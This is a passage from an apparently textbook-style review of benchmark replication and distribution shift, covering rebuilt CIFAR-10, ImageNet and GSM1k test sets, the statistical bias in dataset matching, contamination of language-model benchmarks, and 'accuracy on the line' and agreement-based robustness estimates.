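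Every model did worse on the new sets. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
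| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

### Why the slopes count against adaptive overfitting

New accuracy was close to a linear function of original accuracy on both benchmarks. In percentages, the fitted lines are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

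ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both slopes are clearly above 1. The order of the models also hardly changed; AlexNet, for example, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet sets.

Adaptive overfitting should instead shrink the lead of later models on new images. Those models come from more rounds of tuning against the same test images, so more of their apparent progress should be specific to that set. On CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake beats VGG-15 by 4.1 points on the original set and 8.1 points on the new one. If half of the original lead came from tuning, the lead would be only about two points on fresh images of the same kind. Tuning would also tend to change the models' ranking, because some developers tune more than others.

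The size of the slope is less informative than its not being below 1. A model that is already right 98% of the time has few mistakes to add when a test gets slightly harder, so its drop will be small in percentage points. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

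accuracy = Φ[(s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)]

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. VGG-15's drop from 93.0% to 84.9% is 0.44 on this scale. Subtracting 0.44 from the other CIFAR-10 models' original scores on the same scale predicts new accuracies of 95.5% for the best model and 73.2% for random features. The actual accuracies were 95.5% and 73.1%. All seven models in the main results fit to within one percentage point. A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to produce the slope of 1.69, and the better models' smaller drops don't necessarily mean they are more robust.

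If adaptive overfitting had grown over time, later models would show a larger shift on this scale. There is no such trend on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. The difference could come from slight adaptive overfitting, or from the new photographs varying slightly more in difficulty than the originals.

Tuning might also have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot exclude this, but another of their experiments provides some evidence against a large effect. They pooled the original CIFAR-10 training and test images, repeatedly held out a different 10,000 former training images, and retrained three models on the rest. VGG-15 scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, compared with 93.6% on the official test set. If tuning had inflated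 the official score by several points, the held-out scores should have been lower. The check is imperfect because developers had chosen their settings while training on those same images. For a cleaner check, Recht and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks keep a random part of the test set hidden for several years. The hidden part would come from the same distribution, so any drop beyond sampling error would be an adaptivity gap.

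### The search for what had changed

If tuning did not cause the drop, something about the images did. Recht and colleagues checked several possible explanations on CIFAR-10, and none came close to accounting for it.

One form of contamination explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt test set. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images, or 8%, were near-copies of training images, and most models got almost all of these right. If a model with 93% accuracy overall got all of them right, its accuracy on the other 92% of images would be (0.93 − 0.08)/0.92, or 92.4%. The near-copies therefore added about 0.6 points to its original score, while models with similar accuracy dropped by eight or nine points.

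Retuning a VGG model's settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to its training data raised accuracy from 84.9% to 85.1% in one split and 85.4% in another, although this added only 1,000 images to the original 50,000. A network trained to tell old images from new was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

People did not find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong, about 5% of each set, and scored 0.8 points higher on average on the new ones. They labelled only 115 new images, so this is weak evidence about small differences, but a drop as large as the models' would probably have shown up.

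The ImageNet experiments provided a stronger clue. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only the rule for choosing photographs based on the workers' selections.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 |
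| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. Recht and colleagues conclude that the models fail to generalise to slightly harder images. However, the original ImageNet photographs had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment. By this measure the matched set is slightly easier than the original, but models still lost almost 12 points on it.

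### A bias from noisy matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this drop in accuracy to measurement error. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all workers who would select it. Photographs straight from Flickr have lower true frequencies on average than those in ImageNet, which had already passed a selection. So when eight of ten workers select a photograph, that result is more likely to overstate its true frequency if the photograph came from Flickr. Matching Flickr and ImageNet photographs by observed frequency therefore lets harder images into the new set.

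They compare this to flipping coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time. Its record will be identical to a trick coin's, and only more flips can show that it is fair.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show how large the bias can be. They let the true frequency s follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among Flickr photographs and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and with α = β = 2 the two averages are 0.5 and 0.6. If k of n workers select a photograph, researchers match the two sets by accepting it with a probability proportional to how common that result is in ImageNet divided by how common it is on Flickr. For these distributions, that ratio is proportional to k + α.

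With perfect measurement, the chance of acceptance would be proportional to s, so a photograph that nobody recognised would never get in. With ten workers and α = 2, a photograph that none of them selects still has a sixth of the chance of one that all ten select (2 against 12). Since k averages ns, a photograph with true frequency s gets in with a probability proportional to ns + α. Multiplying this by the Flickr distribution gives the distribution of true frequencies in the new set:

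[n/(n + α + β)] × ImageNet distribution + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] × Flickr distribution

With ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the new set follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the unfiltered one. The average true frequency is then 0.57, when it should be 0.6. The researchers cannot detect the shortfall from the original readings, because they chose the photographs to make those readings average 0.6. With 40 workers, 91% of the set would follow the intended distribution, but no finite number of workers would remove the bias entirely.

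Engstrom and colleagues then showed the real photographs to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set, which had previously appeared to be two points ahead. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened workers more strictly. The stricter screening should not affect the comparison, since workers could not tell which set a photograph came from. The original data also contain signs of the same bias, because the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when the researchers matched photographs using five of the original workers instead of ten.

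To correct for the bias, they estimated what accuracy on the new photographs would be if their true selection frequencies had the ImageNet distribution p₁(s):

adjusted accuracy = ∫ P(correct | s) p₁(s) ds

Nobody can observe s, so the corrected drop was estimated in three ways. Treating the 40-worker frequencies as exact cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some of the same bias remains in that figure. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6. Fitting smooth distributions for s that accounted for the noise in the workers' choices left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

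The correction also lowers the slope for ImageNet, from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their sample of models to 1.01 ± 0.09. This fits the difficulty model, since a smaller increase in difficulty should bring the slope closer to 1, but it slightly weakens the case against adaptive overfitting. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original set. If the slope were 0.92, the bottom of the interval, about two of those points could come from tuning, though most of the progress would still be real.

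The remaining 3.6 points may come from adaptive overfitting, further bias, or some other difference between the images. For example, two groups of annotators, several years apart, approved the original ImageNet photographs, while only one group approved the new ones. If the groups judged by slightly different standards, the originals would be clearer examples of their classes.

### Harder for whom?

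Selection frequency explains about eight of the 11.7 points, but those eight points are still errors on correctly labelled photographs. If people also find these photographs harder, the errors are weak evidence of what the models rely on. Otherwise, the models are missing something the photographs contain.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five members of the research team trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 photographs from the original set and 1,000 from the rebuilt one in random order. While labelling, they could consult a written guide and 100 example photographs of each class. Because many photographs show several objects, an answer counted as correct if it matched anything the photograph validly showed. The table gives the results for three models and two of the people, and also for the photographs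 that people typically labelled within a minute.

| Labeller | All: original | All: new | Quickly labelled: original | Quickly labelled: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points across the 72 models in the study. No person's accuracy changed by as much as one point, although with 1,000 photographs per set, each change has a margin of error of about two points. A ceiling on accuracy cannot explain the difference between people and models, since person A was less accurate than AdvProp on the original photographs and more accurate on the new ones. Three of the five people had seen the photographs months earlier, when they reviewed the labels. The accuracy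 of the two who had not, including person D, fell by only 0.9 and 0.7 points.

These results make it unlikely that wrong labels or missing information caused most of the models' drop. How hard the photographs are for people explains only part of it. When the comparison included only photographs that people labelled quickly, FixRes's drop was 3.9 points instead of 5.9.

All the models seem to share a weakness, possibly because they share a narrow assumption. Photographs that nearly every worker selects probably show typical objects in clear view, and models may depend on typical objects and clear views more than people do. The rebuilt set does not show which feature of the photographs is responsible, but Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses. To test one, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the photograph the same.

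### Photographs with several valid labels

A later reply emphasises the scoring more. The standard measure accepts one label per photograph, so a model that answers "keyboard" for a picture of a desk with a keyboard on it may be marked wrong. If pictures with several objects are more common in the new set, accuracy will fall even if the models recognise objects equally well.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of the new photographs have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. They tested 315 models and found that accuracy on the new photographs dropped by about 6 to 14 points under the standard measure. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models dropped by less than a point. A third measure lets the model make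 as many guesses as the photograph has labels, and averages accuracy over groups of photographs with the same number of labels. On that measure, the drops ranged from 0 to 6 points.

The two sets of labels come from different projects, which weakens the comparison. The labels for the original photographs come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The researchers kept the original label without human review if all the models used to propose labels agreed with it, so only 24,889 images went to human raters. Many of the others may contain further objects that nobody recorded, so 16% could be a considerable underestimate.

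Labelling the new photographs more completely would also count more of a model's answers on them as correct, which would shrink the drop artificially. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues, based on 1,000 photographs from each set, that 30.0% of the original photographs and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. The difference is about four points, far smaller than 32. Shankar and colleagues also used the same reviewers for both sets, so their range of 5 to 8 points is the better guide to the drop that remains when any valid label counts. Even with the more favourable labels, Anzaku and colleagues find that some of the drop persists among photographs with the same number of labels.

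### New arithmetic problems

Memorised test items are a bigger concern for language models than they were for these image classifiers, because language models' training data include much of the public web. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt GSM8K, the collection of word problems that GSM-Symbolic edits. The new version, GSM1k, contains 1,205 new problems written by people without help from a language model.

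Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. The researchers started with 2,108 new problems and discarded those for which a second person got a different answer, which left 1,419. A final audit left 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the two distributions of answers as similar as possible. This guards against the confound that Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic, though it matches only the answers, not the numbers in the questions.

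Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the new problems were comparable:

- They gave 19 people sets of five problems, four old and one new, and rewarded them for spotting the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would succeed in 20%. Chance alone produces a difference this large about one time in nine.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
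- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models whose training data predate GSM8K's publication in 2021, and found very little difference between the two sets. Models of that generation solve few such problems, however, so they had little accuracy to lose.

The timed test was too small to rule out by itself that the new problems were about 10% slower to solve. The best control comes from the main results. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, with drops of up to 8 points. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, had almost no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. If GSM1k were harder, all of them should have lost accuracy. A small increase in difficulty might not show up in models with high scores, but Zhang and colleagues also compared models with similar GSM8K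 scores and found large drops in some and none in others.

The drops are also large enough to be real. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two tests of this size is about three points. A two-point drop in one model would mean little, but chance can hardly explain a drop of eight points or a consistent pattern across a model family. Unlike the ImageNet drop, which was nearly uniform across models and so seemed to come from the images, the GSM1k drop depends on who trained the model, which suggests that it comes from the training.

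### What the old items reveal about training

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. For a text of c characters, the score is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of text, xᵢ, given all the text before it. Models usually assign higher probability to text that was in their training data. Dividing by the number of characters lets us compare models that split text into different pieces.

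Models that assigned higher probabilities to the old problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which fits better with the other reported measure of rank agreement, a Kendall's τ of 0.29. On that reading, these probabilities explain only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of drops. A model may also assign the old problems a high probability because it predicts mathematical text well in general. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to old and new problems would help to separate that from memorisation.

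Several models do not fit the simple explanation that contamination causes the drop. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the old problems the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd, which was trained with a reward model that scores each step of a solution, had one of the largest drops but assigned the old problems relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have passed on information about the correct chains of reasoning. The Llemma models assigned the old problems high probability but their accuracy dropped very little, even though their public training data contain a few GSM8K examples.

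Developers can inflate a benchmark score without training on any test problems. They may collect training problems that closely resemble those in the benchmark, or save many versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on the benchmark. The second practice is adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues had looked for it in image classifiers and found little. GSM1k can detect the total inflation but cannot show how much comes from each cause.

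A model whose score drops can still solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model solves new problems just as well whether or not it has seen the old ones.

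### Memorised items and narrow assumptions

A model that has memorised test items has an advantage on those items only. A narrow input assumption helps with every item that shares the relevant regularity, including new ones. Suppose that one model solves 70% of unfamiliar problems of any style and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the published ones. Another has memorised nothing but relies on a habit of the benchmark's writers, such as mentioning only numbers that the solution needs. Their scores might look like this:

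| Model | Published problems | Rebuilt problems | Problems in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised a fifth of the answers | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Relies on the writers' habit | 76% | 76% | 60% |

The rebuilt test exposes only the memorised answers, because its writers imitated the original problems and probably reproduced the habit as well. A drop in score on a faithful copy is therefore better evidence of memorisation or adaptive overfitting than of a narrow assumption, and a model whose score doesn't drop may still make narrow assumptions. GPT models lost little or nothing on GSM1k, but GPT-4o lost about 32 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to problems of the same kind.

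The selection of photographs for the ImageNet copy differed slightly from the original's, and because of this accidental shift, the drop in accuracy on the copy is informative about the models' sensitivity. The copy kept the original labelling procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* relabelled the original images with a new procedure to test whether researchers had begun to overfit to the way ImageNet's labels were made. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. Some of those gains may therefore have come from predicting the labellers' habits, which would also raise scores on a new test set labelled in the same way. But accepting several labels per image also raises the scores of older models and leaves less room for improvement, so the smaller gains are not all evidence of overfitting.

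## Comparisons across many models

ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, lost 11.3 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet set. Every ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested lost a similar amount, so the figure is a poor guide to how ResNet-152 differs from the rest. Before treating a drop as evidence about one model, an investigator needs to know how much accuracy other models lose under the same shift.

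### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They trained each model on one distribution and plotted its accuracy on held-out data from that distribution against its accuracy on a shifted test set.

Both axes use the scale from the difficulty model for rebuilt test sets, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), known as the probit scale. It puts 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2, so it stretches out differences near 100%. On many shifts, the models then fell close to a straight line:

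Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(development accuracy) + b

The table gives the R² of the fitted line for several shifts.

| Development data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with ImageNet photographs | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
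| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 changed its accuracy, but only moved the network along the line that relates accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. Standard theory does not predict this. It bounds the gap between the two accuracies by some measure of the distance between the distributions, so models with equal development scores could still differ widely after a shift.

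Models do differ widely on some shifts. Camelyon17 tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue images, and its shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on development data scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Since some models lost almost no accuracy, the new images must still contain the information the task needs. A large drop on Camelyon17 is therefore much better evidence about the individual model than a large drop on the rebuilt ImageNet set.

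The line was also poor for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. With simple random noise added to the images, R² was only 0.44.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line arises. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and inputs with d dimensions. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, and its accuracy satisfies

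Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖)

The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(development accuracy) + (β/γσ)(θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, for example, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82% and an accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

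The line disappears if someone chooses Δ to suit a particular θ, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they designed a small shift for one network. It also disappears if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. For a classifier that uses a direction with variance v, noise with variance s multiplies the probit score by √(v/(v + s)). If s is 1 and two classifiers both start at 90% accuracy, one that uses a direction with variance 1 falls to 82%, and one that uses a direction with variance 0.1 falls to 65%.

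Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as the theoretical model predicts. But the model covers only linear classifiers with two classes, and it does not explain why natural shifts between sets of photographs so often produce a line.

### Effective robustness

Models with different development scores are hard to compare directly. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but loses far more. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a line to ordinary models and measure how far a given model f lies above or below it:

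ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − L(development accuracy of f)

Here L gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, and ρ is the model's effective robustness. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however much its accuracy drops.

For ImageNet, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with 80% accuracy will score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%, on the rebuilt set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 on probit axes for a different selection of models, which gives 68.7%. A fall from 80% to 68% is therefore ordinary. The score is 0.6 points below the first line (ρ = −0.6), which is within the sampling error of about one point, and Miller and colleagues conjecture that models trained in the usual way on ImageNet alone stay within about one point of the line. A fall to 60% gives a ρ of −8.6, which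 neither chance nor the difficulty common to all models can explain.

Something particular to that model must be responsible, but it could be contamination rather than a narrow assumption. An ordinary model that scores 60% on the rebuilt set would score about 72% on the original. If it had trained on some of the original test images, its score on the original set could have risen from 72% to 80%, which would put it at the same point on the plot.

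A position above the line can also mislead. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above a probit line. If the 80% model guesses on half of all images, it scores about 40% on the original set and 34% on the rebuilt one. Baek and colleagues' line predicts 29% on the rebuilt set for a model with that original score, so the mixture has an effective robustness of about 5 points, even though guessing made the model less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces. Models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same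 model without such training.

A stress test built from one model's failures will also make that model look unusually fragile. ImageNet-A, for example, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while among stronger models every extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

### Two readings of a common drop

Effective robustness removes the part of the drop that all models share, but that part still needs an explanation. The shifted inputs may be harder for any classifier, or the models may all rely on the same narrow assumption because they learned from the same data. In the second case, subtracting the shared drop would hide the overfitting that the investigator is looking for.

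A line by itself is compatible with both. An approximate line results when a weaker model seldom gets an item right that a stronger one gets wrong and the shift does not much change how often this happens, a condition that Mania and Sra proposed and Miller and colleagues discuss. Models could make such similar errors because some items are hard for all models or because the models share training data.

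Other observations can separate the two readings:

| Observation | If the shifted inputs are harder | If the models share a narrow assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People label both sets | Their accuracy falls too | Their accuracy hardly changes |
| Models learn from broader data | They lose about as much | They lose less |
| Models learn from plenty of shifted data | They still score lower on it | They recover most of the loss |

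Models would also recover after training on shifted data if the labelling rule had changed, so the last comparison needs a separate check of the labels.

Human accuracy on ImageNet suggests that the models share a weakness, since the people Shankar and colleagues tested did about equally well on the original and rebuilt sets. The contrast with models is clearest for the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where knowing dog breeds doesn't help. The best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the original and 89% on the rebuilt one.

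Human performance is a less certain standard for judging models when the shift damages the image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people and models on images with altered contrast or with coarse or fine detail filtered out. Accuracy fell for both as the distortion grew, so some of the models' drop reflects real difficulty. But under moderate distortion, people's errors matched one another's better than they matched the models', so similar drops in average accuracy can come from different mistakes.

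Broader training data give a more mixed result. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 without further training, which is possible because ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes. These models formed their own line. They lost less accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 set than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the rebuilt images being harder for current methods. Fine-tuning the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 moved them onto the same line as models trained on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if training on CIFAR-10 teaches models a shared assumption.

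For the wildlife cameras, by contrast, models pretrained on ImageNet still followed a different line from models trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet's photographs cover more camera angles than the wildlife training set. Pretraining made no such difference for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

The quantity of data seems to matter less than its variety. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Of the 86 models in their study that used a method meant to improve robustness, few gained anything on natural shifts. Some models with much larger and more varied training sets gained a little. In the best case, a model that used 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet set, compared with the 8.6 predicted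 by the line. Another model trained on the same images was slightly below the line. Either most of the remaining drop comes from difficulty that people do not experience, or the larger photograph collections share much of ImageNet's narrowness.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes from more than 60 distribution shifts that sensitivity to them is probably a property of the benchmark datasets and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it. The evidence includes results on SQuAD, which tests models with questions about Wikipedia passages. Miller built three new versions with text from other sources, and the drops in score were again large, uniform and close to linear in the original score.

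### Training data and language models

A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether the line moves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of language models during training. They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct text, and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. The relation followed a curve:

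L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection of text moved it slightly. Changing the model's size or the training algorithm's settings had little effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. New training data would not have moved the curve if the difficulty of the benchmark questions alone determined it, so the result supports the view that models resemble one another under shift largely because they learned from the same data.

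Even when loss follows a regular curve across models, accuracy may not follow a line. Mamba's loss on one set of science questions followed the curve, although its accuracy never rose above chance. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks perplexity, a measure based on loss, across the checkpoints of one model. On familiar data, perplexity and the accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94. But on shifted data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because perplexity heavily penalized the mistakes of checkpoints that had grown more confident.

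### When better models do worse

Sometimes the line slopes downwards, as the earlier example of models A and B shows. A model that follows the cue on a share *w* of inputs scores 90 + 5*w* percent on development data and 90 − 30*w* percent on the shifted data, so each point gained on the development score lowers the shifted score by six points.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found inverse relations between development and shifted accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every pretrained network, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The development scores covered a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues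 also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed the downward trend clearly, along with an upward one.

Earlier studies could easily miss this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and left a vertical band. They also found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They interpret the possible patterns as follows:

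| Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | Underspecification |
| Horizontal line at low shifted accuracy | Shift too severe for anything learned to carry over |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with a harder training task |
| Falling line | The best development score requires features that mislead after the shift |

The last row corresponds to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. When this happens, a developer who picks models by development accuracy will discard the ones that transfer best, and a study that selects models the same way will omit them.

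Errors in the training labels can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as development accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images after making the region of the world a cue for the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every label, the relation became negative. It was weaker but still positive for models that had not fitted all the wrong labels.

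To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the task, and a shift in those features then causes new errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier that gives weight to many such features must have high shifted error. In their simulations, adding data with noisy labels raised development accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. The corruption in the satellite experiment was extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common.

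### Agreement on the line

Placing a model relative to the line requires labeling the shifted inputs, which is often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, right or wrong, on development data and on shifted data. On probit axes, agreement fell on a clear line in the same cases as accuracy did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

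A developer can therefore fit the agreement line from unlabelled inputs and apply it to a model's known development accuracy. For the rebuilt ImageNet set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, so it predicts 70.7% for a model that scored 80%, two points more than the accuracy line predicts. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses the model's agreement with each of the other models on the shifted inputs. The table compares ALine-D's average error, in percentage points, with that of a leading method based on models' confidence.

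| Shifted data | ALine-D | Confidence method |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The errors are largest for Camelyon17 and the wildlife camera data, where agreement does not follow a clear line, so a developer would at least have a warning. The method does not need many separately trained models, since checkpoints from one training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 points on a rebuilt ImageNet set. But the two lines matched only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match.

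The method could fail when models rely on the same cue. Two copies of model A, which always follows the cue, agree on every input before and after the shift, so their agreement would not reveal that their accuracy had fallen from 95% to 60%. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reports that estimators of this kind, including Baek and colleagues', often overestimate accuracy, especially when the shift is large.

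Mishra and Liu instead improve a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that puts an upper limit on the error. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on development data and contradict it as often as possible on the new inputs. The limit is

error on new inputs ≤ development error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on development data) + sampling allowance

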